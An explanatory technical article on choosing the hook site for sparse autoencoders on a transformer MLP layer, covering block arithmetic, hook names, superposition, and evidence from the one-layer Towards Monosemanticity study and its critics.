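# Where to Train a Sparse Autoencoder on a Transformer's MLP Layer: Hidden Neurons, MLP Output or Residual Stream

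## Three places to read an MLP layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, use SAEs because individual activation values rarely make sense on their own. A transformer language model produces many vectors for each token (a word or part of a word) in its input, so researchers must choose which ones to train the SAE on. Around each multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, they usually choose from three: the hidden neurons inside the MLP, the MLP's output vector, and the residual stream to which that output is added. The hook site is the point where researchers read the vectors and put edited ones back.

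People argue about which of the three places to use, even though only one matrix multiplication and one addition separate them. Following a single token through the arithmetic makes it easier to see why.

### One token through a block

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part, which works on each position separately. The residual stream runs through the whole stack: one vector per token, of width d_model, which starts as the token's embedding and to which every attention and MLP part adds its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum for block i as

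r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. For a plain MLP, the steps inside one block are these:

1. r_mid = r_in + a. The block adds the attention output to the incoming stream.
2. x = norm(r_mid). A normalisation step rescales a copy of the stream. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides each coordinate by the root mean square of them all and then multiplies by a learned gain.
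3. z = W_in x + b_in. The up-projection maps the copy to a wider vector, of width d_mlp.
4. h = σ(z). A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, acts on each coordinate by itself. The entries of h are the hidden neurons.
5. m = W_out h + b_out. The down-projection maps back to width d_model. This is the MLP output. (Some models have no biases.)
6. r_out = r_mid + m. The block adds the MLP output to the stream.

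The best-known SAE study of an MLP, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), used a very small transformer with one layer, a residual stream of width 128 and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the residual stream has width 4,096 and each MLP has 14,336 hidden neurons. The hidden vector is four times as wide as either the residual stream or the MLP output in the small model, and three and a half times as wide in Llama. Since W_out has fewer rows than columns, many different hidden vectors produce the same output.

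| Site | Symbol | Width in the one-layer model | Width in Llama 3.1 8B | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | h | 512 | 14,336 | The MLP's intermediate values for this token |
| MLP output | m | 128 | 4,096 | What this MLP alone adds to the stream |
| Residual stream | r_out | 128 | 4,096 | The embedding plus every attention and MLP output so far |

GPT-J and the Pythia models use a different order. Their attention and MLP layers both read the stream as it enters the block, and the block adds both outputs to the stream at the end. Step 1 then has no separate result, but h, m and r_out still exist.

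### What the autoencoder does with the vector

Call the chosen vector x, of width n, whichever site it comes from. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained has an encoder, which turns x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The vectors dᵢ are the columns of the decoder matrix, each of length 1, and together they form the dictionary. A feature, in this usage, is one unit of the SAE: it has an activation fᵢ on every token and a fixed direction dᵢ, and nothing in the definition requires that a person could say what it stands for. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

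‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. The columns have unit length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without making the activations any sparser.

Later SAEs vary the activation function and the penalty. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released several hundred SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. These use a JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Their penalty counts the active features instead of summing their sizes. The typical length of the vectors can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the same λ can have a very different effect at each. *Gemma Scope* therefore divides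 each site's vectors by a fixed number that makes their mean squared length 1.

The expansion factor is the number of features divided by n. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 features (1×) to 131,072 (256×) and focused on one with 4,096 features, which is 8× for their 512 neurons. On the MLP output or the residual stream of the same model, 4,096 features would be 32×. At the same expansion factor, an SAE on this model's hidden neurons therefore has four times as many features as one at either of the other sites.

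Two numbers usually describe how well a trained SAE does. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and lower means sparser. Loss recovered concerns the language model's own performance. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x, measure the next-token prediction loss, and compare it with the loss when they replace x by zeros (zero ablation):

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

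A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than zeros scores 0%. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for their 4,096-feature dictionary, so the SAE's errors increase the model's loss by 21% as much as removing the MLP would. SAE papers commonly plot this score against the number of active features, since an SAE can always improve its reconstruction by using more of them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does so for layer 20 of Gemma 7B, at the MLP output, the residual stream after the MLP, and a site within attention.

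Loss recovered is hard to compare across sites because its denominator, the loss added by zeroing the site, changes from one site to another. Suppose an SAE adds 0.05 to the loss. If zeroing the site adds 0.25, the score is 80%. If zeroing the site adds 5, which is more like the effect of zeroing the entire residual stream partway through the model, the same 0.05 increase scores 99%. In a plain MLP, zeroing h has the same effect as zeroing m apart from the bias, so those two sites do share a scale. Lieberum and colleagues use delta loss as their main measure, which is L_SAE − L_model with no division. They also report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. This measures only how closely the SAE reconstructs the vector, so an SAE could do well on it while missing a small component that the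 model's predictions depend on.

### Neurons, superposition and privileged bases

An SAE on h is useful because many hidden neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. For example, one neuron in the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. (Here "feature" means something the model represents, which an SAE's features may not match.) These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another. The interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are active on each token, and this sparsity also gives an SAE a chance of recovering the features.

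A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as a small counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. In their example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's successor perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition. A polysemantic neuron is a reason to suspect superposition, but confirming it takes other evidence.

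Whether it makes sense to ask about individual coordinates depends on the site. A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. Arora and colleagues, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), say this happens when the architecture applies an operation that is not preserved under rotation of the vector, which encourages features to line up with the coordinates.

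Of the three sites, only the hidden neurons have a privileged basis by design, because of the ReLU in step 4 above. For example, applying ReLU to z = (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that a quarter turn anticlockwise gives (0, 1). Rotating z first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The order changes the result, so the axes along which ReLU operates are special.

The residual stream, by contrast, can be rotated without changing the function the model computes. If we apply any rotation Q to everything that writes into the stream, and apply its inverse inside every matrix that reads from it, each reader receives what it received before. RMSNorm doesn't prevent this, because rotation preserves a vector's length and we can move the learned gains into the matrix that follows. The same argument covers the MLP output, which uses the stream's coordinates and, in the plain block above, is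 added to the stream without first passing through a coordinate-wise nonlinearity.

The transformer architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but a trained model's stream may still have a few unusual coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that some coordinates are special in practice. They tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. They confidently rule out layer normalisation and the limited precision of floating-point numbers as causes.

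The SAE's loss does not depend on the basis, since rotating x, the encoder and the dictionary together leaves both of its terms unchanged. The basis matters when comparing a feature with the neurons to see whether the SAE found anything they did not already show.

### Hook names

Much work on SAEs refers to sites by their names in TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and editing the activations of language models. Its hook points, as TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes them, are named modules that normally pass their input through unchanged. A user can attach a function to one of them to record the vector, alter it or replace it. For block i, the three sites are:

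- hidden neurons: `blocks.{i}.mlp.hook_post`
- MLP output: `blocks.{i}.hook_mlp_out`
- residual stream after the MLP: `blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post`

These are the older names. TransformerLens's newer interface, TransformerBridge, uses new names (the last of the three becomes `blocks.{i}.hook_out`) but accepts the old ones as aliases. The older interface folds the normalisation gains into neighbouring matrices and centres some of the weights, while the newer one keeps the weights as published. Activations with the same name can therefore differ between the two, and an SAE trained on one version may fit the other badly.

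Papers use these terms less consistently than the hook names. Bricken and colleagues use "MLP activations" to mean h, as do Arora and colleagues, who contrast it with "MLP outputs". Other writers use the phrase for the MLP's output, and an "MLP SAE" in *Gemma Scope* is one trained on that output. "Neuron" also varies in meaning. Arora and colleagues refer to a neuron basis for the residual stream, where a neuron is just a coordinate. The quickest way to tell where a paper trained its SAE is to check the width of the SAE's input, since an input of width d_mlp can only come from inside the MLP.

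### Two traps

Width does not settle everything. Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP, which replaces steps 3 and 4 with two up-projections and a product:

h = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. "After the nonlinearity" could now mean σ(W_gate x), before the product, or it could mean h, after it. Both have width d_mlp. Suppose that for some neuron the first factor is 2 and the second is 0. Read before the product, the neuron looks active, yet it contributes nothing to the output. If the second factor is −3, the neuron contributes −6 times its column of W_out. What W_out multiplies is the product, so the product is the counterpart of h in the plain MLP.

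In TransformerLens' *gated_mlp module* documentation, `hook_post` is the input to the down-projection, which is the product, and `hook_pre` is the output of the gate projection before σ. With TransformerBridge, these inner hooks fire only after the user turns on its compatibility mode. Otherwise, only the MLP's input and output are available.

The second trap is a further normalisation at the end of the MLP. In Gemma 2, as implemented in MaxText, an open-source library of language-model code, a norm rescales the MLP's output before the block adds it to the stream. "MLP output" could therefore mean either of two vectors of width d_model, W_out h or its normalised version. Lieberum and colleagues trained their MLP SAEs on the normalised version, which is the one added to the stream. The norm divides by a different number on each token, so the two vectors differ by more than a change of units.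 With the norm, a feature's effect on the stream depends on everything else the MLP produced for that token. Without it, each hidden neuron's contribution to the stream through W_out is in fixed proportion to its activation.

The hook name may not reveal which version one has. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 2 under `blocks.2.hook_mlp_out`, which doesn't mention the norm. According to TransformerLens' *block module* documentation, that hook points to the MLP's own output by default, but the code for a particular model can redirect hook names; its example moves the attention hook to a point after the norm. In a block that runs attention first, a user can check by subtracting the stream before the MLP (`hook_resid_mid`) from the stream after it. The difference must equal the vector that the block added. For that check, `hook_resid_mid` should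 be the input to the second normalisation, as the block documentation describes it. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* instead lists it as the output of attention, which is only one term of the sum that forms the stream at that point.

Researchers have not settled on one site. Bricken and colleagues trained on hidden neurons. Lieberum and colleagues chose the MLP output, the residual stream and a site within attention, and released no SAEs on hidden neurons. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, part of a newer suite for Gemma 3, again offers SAEs on the MLP output and the residual stream, and adds transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. Those who favour hidden neurons say that the layer's nonlinear computation happens there and that an explanation of the layer has to go through them. Others favour the MLP output because the rest of the model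 receives only m, a much narrower vector. Those who favour the residual stream care more about what the model represents at that depth, whatever its source, than about what one layer did.

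## The case for hidden neurons, and why the one-layer studies chose them

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and trained their SAE on its hidden neurons. These two choices are easy to confuse. Some of their reasons justify the small model and would apply equally to an SAE trained on the MLP output. The argument for hidden neurons is narrower and starts from a model with no MLP.

### What the nonlinearity leaves behind

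Take a one-layer transformer that has attention but no MLP, and ignore normalisation for the moment. The embedding matrix E turns a token into a vector of width d_model. The unembedding matrix U turns the final residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Let wₜ be a vector with a 1 in the slot of the token at position t and zeros elsewhere. With a single attention head, which gives position s the weight αₜₛ and applies a fixed matrix V to what it finds there, the logits at position t are

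logitsₜ = U E wₜ + Σₛ αₜₛ U V E wₛ

Multiplying each run of matrices together gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For example, the table U E lists how much each current token raises the score of each possible next token. Both tables connect tokens to tokens, so nobody has to work out what the numbers in the residual stream mean. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* analysed one-layer attention-only models this way.

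An MLP adds another term to the logits:

U W_out ReLU(W_in r_mid + b_in)

The weight matrices in the MLP term can't be multiplied into a single matrix, because ReLU is applied between W_in and W_out. The term is linear for any fixed set of active neurons, but the set changes from token to token, and there are far too many possible sets to analyze one by one. Bricken and colleagues describe a one-layer model with an MLP as, in some sense, the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". They chose its hidden neurons because they could not eliminate these activations by rewriting the model algebraically.

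Why not take the MLP output, which is only one matrix further on? A dictionary for h gives a dictionary for m at no extra cost. If h ≈ b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ, then

m ≈ W_out b_d + b_out + Σᵢ fᵢ W_out dᵢ

so each feature keeps its activation and its direction passes through W_out. The reverse does not work, because W_out discards at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of h in the one-layer model. An SAE on h can therefore describe both the layer's internal values and its output, although the next section takes up the objection that the internal values are the wrong target, since the rest of the model never receives them.

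Bricken and colleagues also expected to find more features than neurons in h. Each extra feature would let the layer do more nonlinear computation with the same 512 ReLUs. The ReLU gives h a privileged basis, which made it meaningful to test whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. On the MLP output, the same test would compare the features with coordinates that nobody had reason to think meaningful.

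Even so, they did not rule out the other sites. In a footnote they mention that one could decompose the residual stream, or the keys, queries and outputs of attention heads, in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published a month earlier, treats the site as a setting of the method, which can be the residual stream, the MLP sublayer or the attention head sublayer.

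In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Brian Chen and Chris Olah call the residual stream a less natural target because it has no privileged basis. They add that, for understanding the MLP as a component, superposition inside the MLP is preferable to superposition between the MLP and the residual stream. They had found superposition between the two in a one-layer model that they had pushed towards very sparse activations. One neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to "many of" or "some of", and no other neuron fired to tell the three cases apart. The model still made different, sensible predictions after each by combining the neuron's activation with what was already in the residual stream.

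That example limits the case for h. An SAE trained only on the hidden neurons receives nearly the same vector in all three situations, so it cannot separate them. The model was unusual, because ordinary training does not force neurons to fire so rarely, and the notes contain no estimate of how often this happens in other models.

### Why a single layer

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model because they thought a small model would probably have fewer features, so small dictionaries might cover them all. Small dictionaries take little compute to train and retrain during the search for good settings. They could also train the transformer itself for far longer than its size would normally justify, which they hypothesised would give it cleaner representations in superposition. Neither reason has much to do with the hook site, and the study does not directly test either guess about the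 model's features.

In a one-layer model, only a final layer norm and the unembedding lie between the MLP's output and the logits, so a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear. The one-layer studies relied on this advantage more than any other.

### How they trained it

Towards Monosemanticity used two transformers, A and B, which differ only in their random seed. Each was trained for 100 billion tokens on the Pile, a public text dataset chosen over Anthropic's own data so that others could repeat the work. The training data for the SAEs came from running the models on 40 million passages and recording the hidden neurons' activations after the ReLU for 250 tokens from each passage. This gave 10 billion vectors. Each SAE was trained on just over 8 billion of them, without repeats, in a million batches of 8,192.

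During training, some SAE features stopped firing. At four points in the run, Bricken and colleagues reset these dead features to point towards vectors the SAE was reconstructing badly. In the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely, 168 features still never fired on 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. They set both groups aside, leaving 3,636 features.

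They had tried more powerful methods of dictionary learning and decided against them, partly because an SAE scales better to billions of vectors. Recovering sparse features exactly from a narrower vector is computationally intractable, and they also worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure in h that the transformer itself cannot use. An SAE is built much like an MLP, so it should be roughly as good at separating features as the model under study.

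### From a feature to the next token

The near-linearity of the one-layer model makes it possible to calculate which tokens a feature promotes. The final stream is r_mid + m, and the expression for m above shows that feature i contributes fᵢ W_out dᵢ to it. Before the unembedding comes the layer norm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so a fixed matrix P can do it. Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector. Bricken and colleagues approximate all of the scaling with a fixed diagonal matrix L. Feature i then adds fᵢ vᵢ to the logits, where

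vᵢ = U L P W_out dᵢ

(They treat vectors as rows and so write the factors in the opposite order.) The vector vᵢ contains the feature's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. A positive weight means the feature makes the token more likely. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the weights matter. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift each feature's weights to make their median zero.

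The approximation is less crude than it looks. On any one token, the true standard deviation is a single positive number that divides every coordinate. If we hold it fixed, using the wrong value scales the feature's effect on every logit by the same factor, which doesn't change which tokens the feature favours. However, the approximation ignores that switching a feature on also changes the standard deviation, which alters the effect of everything else in the stream.

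Logit weights are a useful check because they play no part in training the SAE, whose loss depends only on h. An SAE could in principle learn regularities in the text that are present in h but that the model doesn't use. In that case, there would be no reason to expect a feature that fires on Arabic script to also promote Arabic script.

The Arabic-script feature does both. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. Most of its logit weights cluster around zero, and a small separate group far to the right consists mainly of Arabic characters and the byte tokens that begin them. (No single neuron gives this feature away. The section on polysemantic neurons looks at how it spreads across them.)

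Large logit weights do not prove that a feature matters. Its activations might be too small to have any effect, or it might fire only where other features have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely. To test for an effect, Bricken and colleagues subtracted fᵢdᵢ from h at every position of a passage and ran the rest of the model. Without the Arabic feature, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share. They also fixed features at a high value while the model generated text, and the text changed as they expected from their interpretation of each feature.

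A control experiment shows that features can score well on interpretability without reflecting anything the transformer learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys what it has learned but keeps the distribution of its weights, and trained an SAE on the result. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would fire. Based on these predictions, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. Many of them fired on a single token wherever it appeared, which is easy to explain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later raised the same concern.

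The trained and shuffled models differed on a test of logit weights. Claude received a feature's explanation and a mix of random tokens and tokens that the feature strongly promotes, and had to say which might plausibly follow. The median score was 74% for SAE features in the trained model, 53% for its neurons and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model. The shuffled model was expected to score at chance because its output weights are random, but its result means that a good score on this test cannot come from the text alone.

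This evidence supports the choice of a one-layer model more than the choice of h. An SAE trained on the same model's MLP output would also have logit weights, U L P dᵢ, and its training would not use the unembedding either. With hidden neurons, the logit weights also include W_out, another matrix that the SAE's training does not use.

### How interpretable, and how complete

To compare features with neurons more broadly, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random sample without knowing which were which. Polysemantic neurons often look clean if one sees only the examples that activate them most strongly. He therefore rated examples from evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum activation, 412 intervals in all, from 162 features and neurons. The rubric awarded points for:

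- confidence in the interpretation (up to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (up to 5)
- how well the promoted tokens fit it (up to 3, with a possible extra point when the fit was imperfect but the misfits were clearly weaker)
- how specific the interpretation was (up to 3)

The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

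The small sample and single rater are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But part of the score depends on promoted tokens, which are easy to read in a one-layer model and much harder halfway through a deep one. A lower score on a larger model would not necessarily mean worse features.

The features also recur across transformers. Bricken and colleagues paired each feature in transformer A's dictionary with the feature in transformer B's matching dictionary whose activations correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 when they paired neurons instead. The Arabic feature and its counterpart had a correlation of 0.91. This makes it less likely that the features are accidents of one training run, though two models trained on the same text could also share features that mostly reflect that text.

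Bricken and colleagues say the question they are least able to answer is whether the features cover everything the layer does. The 4,096-feature dictionary recovers 79% of the loss, and their largest, with 131,072 features, recovers 94.5%. In an appendix they warn that these figures are probably too high, because the model with its MLP zeroed "may be an especially bad baseline", since the rest of the model learned to work with an MLP in place. They reached similarly high percentages in informal experiments, for which they show no data, by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. An MLP far too small to contain everything the original one does can therefore also score well, so recovering 79% of the loss does not mean that 79% of the layer is understood.

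### Can a linear readout support superposition?

The linearity that makes logit weights possible also seems to undermine the reason for training an overcomplete dictionary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of sparse features y into a shorter vector Wy and then recover it. They compared two ways of reading the features back out:

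linear: y′ = WᵀWy + b

nonlinear: y′ = ReLU(WᵀWy + b)

The linear network always kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions. The ReLU network stored additional features once they were sparse enough. When one feature is active, others that share its dimensions also appear slightly active. A negative bias followed by a ReLU sets these small false readings to zero, which a linear readout cannot do.

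In the one-layer model, only linear maps and a layer norm lie between h and the logits. By this reasoning, the model should gain nothing from representing more than 512 features, or strictly 128, the width of m. The other few thousand would then be an artefact, because an SAE with room for 4,096 features will use that room whether or not the model represents that many.

However, the softmax function that follows the logits also filters out interference, because it turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose a model stores five features in two dimensions, as unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart, and each feature should predict its own token. Let a token's logit be 10 times the dot product between the active vector and that token's feature. When one feature is active, its own token gets a logit of 10, the tokens of its two neighbours get about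 3.1 and the remaining two get about −8.1. After the softmax, the correct token has a probability of 99.8%, so the interference does almost no harm even though the readout is linear and there are more features than dimensions.

The result depends on the loss function. Elhage and colleagues used squared error, which would penalize those stray 3.1s. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Linda and Phil, writing on the forum LessWrong, trained purely linear autoencoders with three, four or five features in two dimensions and compared four losses. Squared error produced embeddings with no consistent pattern, and some features nearly overlapped. Cross-entropy arguably spread the features out best in superposition.

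Their cross-entropy networks only ever had one feature active at a time, and the filter is weaker when several are active. In the five-feature example, if the first and third features are active together, their sum points exactly along the second. The second token then gets a logit of about 6.2 and the two correct tokens get about 1.9 each, so the softmax amplifies the error. With 128 dimensions, there is much more room for nearly perpendicular directions, but how many features the softmax can support still depends on how many are active together.

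*Alternative Models of Superposition* describes a related effect. A fully linear network can use superposition if the loss scores only one target feature, because selecting that feature acts as a "covert non-linearity". A reader objected in a comment that this makes the task too easy, since a real network has to read its features with little interference as well as store them. Next-token prediction also has only one correct token, but it is more demanding than the toy loss because any probability that interference gives to other tokens reduces the correct token's probability.

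The number of features a vector can hold depends on whether a linear readout must be able to recover them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds a gap between the number of features a layer can represent linearly, as a sum of directions, and the number that a linear readout can also recover.

The softmax also permits arrangements that an SAE would handle badly. Chen and Olah give an example in which one neuron x encodes three mutually exclusive features by taking the value 1, 2 or 3. The logits (x, 3x − 3, 5x − 8) are all linear in x and equal (1, 0, −3) at x = 1, (2, 3, 2) at x = 2 and (3, 6, 7) at x = 3, so each value favours a different token. They found such a neuron in another one-layer model with very sparse activations, in which the MLP output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. The neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns, where the model predicted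 words like "was", and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", where the model predicted "acy". These features share a direction and differ only in strength, whereas an SAE mostly distinguishes features by direction.

So the objection does not rule out the extra features, though the softmax does not show that they exist. The better evidence is that features like the Arabic one have sensible effects on the output and reappear in a second transformer. That evidence supports individual features but does not establish whether the true number is nearer 500 or 50,000. Bricken and colleagues suspect that asking for the correct number may not be a well-posed question.

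### From one layer to many

Bricken and colleagues concede in a footnote that near-linearity may make their model a special case. When everything after h is almost linear, training is under particular pressure to store features as directions, and this pressure may be weaker in a deep model. The logit weights are also less informative for an early layer of a deep model, because U L P W_out dᵢ covers only the direct path to the logits, and later attention and MLP layers also use the feature's output. The assumption that a larger activation has a larger effect is close to a fact in a one-layer model, but for deeper models they support it with what they call conjectures and heuristic arguments.

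For reassurance, they cite SAEs trained on models with several layers, some of them trained before their own. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge began with artificial vectors built from known features, twice as many as there were dimensions. A simple SAE recovered almost all of these features, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. They then trained SAEs on the hidden neurons of a small language model with six layers (Bricken and colleagues mistakenly describe it as having one). The results differed enough from those on artificial data that they could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

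Logan Smith later trained an SAE on one MLP layer of a different six-layer model. Bricken and colleagues report that the SAE's features looked interpretable and that one detected dollar signs in LaTeX equations. Smith then applied the method to the same model's residual stream. Neel Nanda, who is outside Anthropic, reproduced the core results of the one-layer study on another one-layer model. This adds to confidence in the method but doesn't show whether it works in deeper models.

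The most direct follow-up was Anthropic's January 2024 report on SAEs for the hidden neurons of an eight-layer transformer. Features in the final layer, layer 7, closely resembled those of the one-layer model. They fired in simple situations, often on a single token, and predicted plausible next tokens. Examples include features for Hebrew, Swedish and LaTeX's math mode. Features in earlier layers were more abstract, and layers 4 to 6 seemed to have the most high-level ones. These included features for causes of death in layer 4, progressive political messages in layer 5 and descriptions of conflict between people in layer 6.

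These observations are qualitative. The team was looking for features relevant to safety, so the examples are not a random sample, and it had not carefully surveyed the layers. It had moderate confidence in the labels, less than in those of the one-layer study, and asked readers to treat them like a biologist's field notes. The notes also describe the middle-layer features almost entirely by what makes them fire, and the shuffled transformer could produce that kind of evidence too.

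The resemblance in the final layer is to be expected, because the last MLP of a deep model, like the only MLP of a one-layer model, affects the current prediction only through the final norm and the unembedding. The logit-weight check therefore applies there unchanged. The argument from the nonlinearity also holds in earlier layers, since each MLP has its own h that multiplying matrices together cannot remove. But researchers need another test of whether the model uses the features in those layers, and Anthropic later trained its larger dictionaries on the residual stream.

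## The case for the MLP output

In a 2023 comment on the one-layer study, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why Bricken and colleagues had trained their SAE on hidden neurons. An MLP affects the rest of a transformer only through m, the vector it adds to the residual stream. If multiplying by W_out removes something in h, no later part of the network receives it, so it cannot change a prediction. On this view, the hidden neurons are an "implementation detail", and an SAE should be trained on m instead.

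The argument depends on what someone means by wanting to understand an MLP. As nostalgebraist pointed out, they may want to know what the layer contributed to the network on a given text and why, or why a particular neuron fired.

Using the features of the one-layer study, a researcher can answer the first question fairly well by listing the active features, saying what in the text activated each of them, and adding up their effects on the logits. The features help much less with the second question. If most feature directions have sizeable entries for many neurons, explaining any one neuron requires a long sum over unrelated features. After seeing a plot of a single direction, nostalgebraist guessed that such directions were typical. Neel Nanda's replication supports the guess, since 92% of the feature directions he examined were spread densely over the neurons.

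nostalgebraist did not think this was a fault. Someone who understands the update has understood everything the layer does for the network, whether or not they can explain neuron 472. But then it is odd to make the SAE reconstruct the neurons.

### Rereading "the" in materials science

In the one-layer model, h has a nearly linear path to the logits, while the path from the text to h runs through attention and a nonlinearity, but researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it. They would call one feature a detector of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and add that it raises the logits of tokens like "zc" and "qn". nostalgebraist proposed describing a feature by its effect on the logits first. The base64 feature is then a direction in the space of logit updates, pointing towards "zc", "qn" and similar tokens. The MLP's update usually has almost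 no component along that direction, and the rare contexts where it has a large one happen to be base64.

This makes some features seem less strange. Claude described one feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary as firing on "the", especially in materials science writing, which is an oddly specific category for a tiny model to have a feature for. But the feature raises the logits of "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering", which often begin noun phrases in materials science. The Pile contains many scientific papers, where such phrases often follow "the". The examples therefore show "the" in materials science, although the feature could fire wherever the same update is useful. nostalgebraist noticed that it also seemed to fire sometimes on "each" and "with" in similar passages.

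Bricken and colleagues partly anticipated this. They write that every feature in a one-layer model can be read as both an "input feature" and an "action feature". For example, their feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "latter". It also fires on "special" and "this", because the same kinds of words follow them.

They also explain why a model might have so many features for a single word. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, their contributions to the logits would add. A token would get one boost for being likely after "the" and another for being likely in physics, but nothing extra for being likely after "the" in physics. A single feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction. The larger dictionaries fit this account, since their narrower versions of the mathematical "the" feature make narrower predictions. One for machine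 learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for field theory promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

A feature's logit weights over the whole vocabulary can be a poor guide to what it does. Bricken and colleagues found a pair of features, one in each of their two transformers, whose activations had a correlation of 0.98. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that follows. Yet their logit weights are negatively correlated, and only the full stop has a large weight in both transformers. The other weights look like interference, which may be harmless because other parts of the model have already made those tokens implausible. Even the closely matched Arabic-script features have logit weights that correlate at only 0.23.

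Bricken and colleagues then multiplied each feature's activation by its logit weight for the actual next token. On this measure, features that fired together in the two transformers also tended to help with the same predictions. This supports nostalgebraist's reading, provided that "direction" means the few tokens a feature affects in practice. An SAE trained on m has no information about which tokens those are, and its squared error also includes the interference.

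### What the down-projection removes

In the one-layer model, W_out maps 512 numbers to 128, so its null space, the set of hidden vectors that it maps to zero, has at least 384 dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the null space has at least 14,336 − 4,096 = 10,240 dimensions. Adding a null-space vector n to a hidden vector h does not change the output, because W_out(h + n) = W_out h.

A smaller matrix makes this concrete. Take four hidden neurons and two output coordinates, and let the rows of W_out be (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Then

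m = (h₁ + h₃, h₂ + h₄)

Suppose neuron 1 fires on Korean text and neuron 3 on HTTP requests, and the hidden vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) both produce the output (1, 0). An SAE on h can have a separate feature for each case, but an SAE on m gets the same vector in both cases, so it can only have one feature that fires on both. One feature is arguably right if the goal is to learn what the layer does for the network, since the layer has the same effect in both cases.

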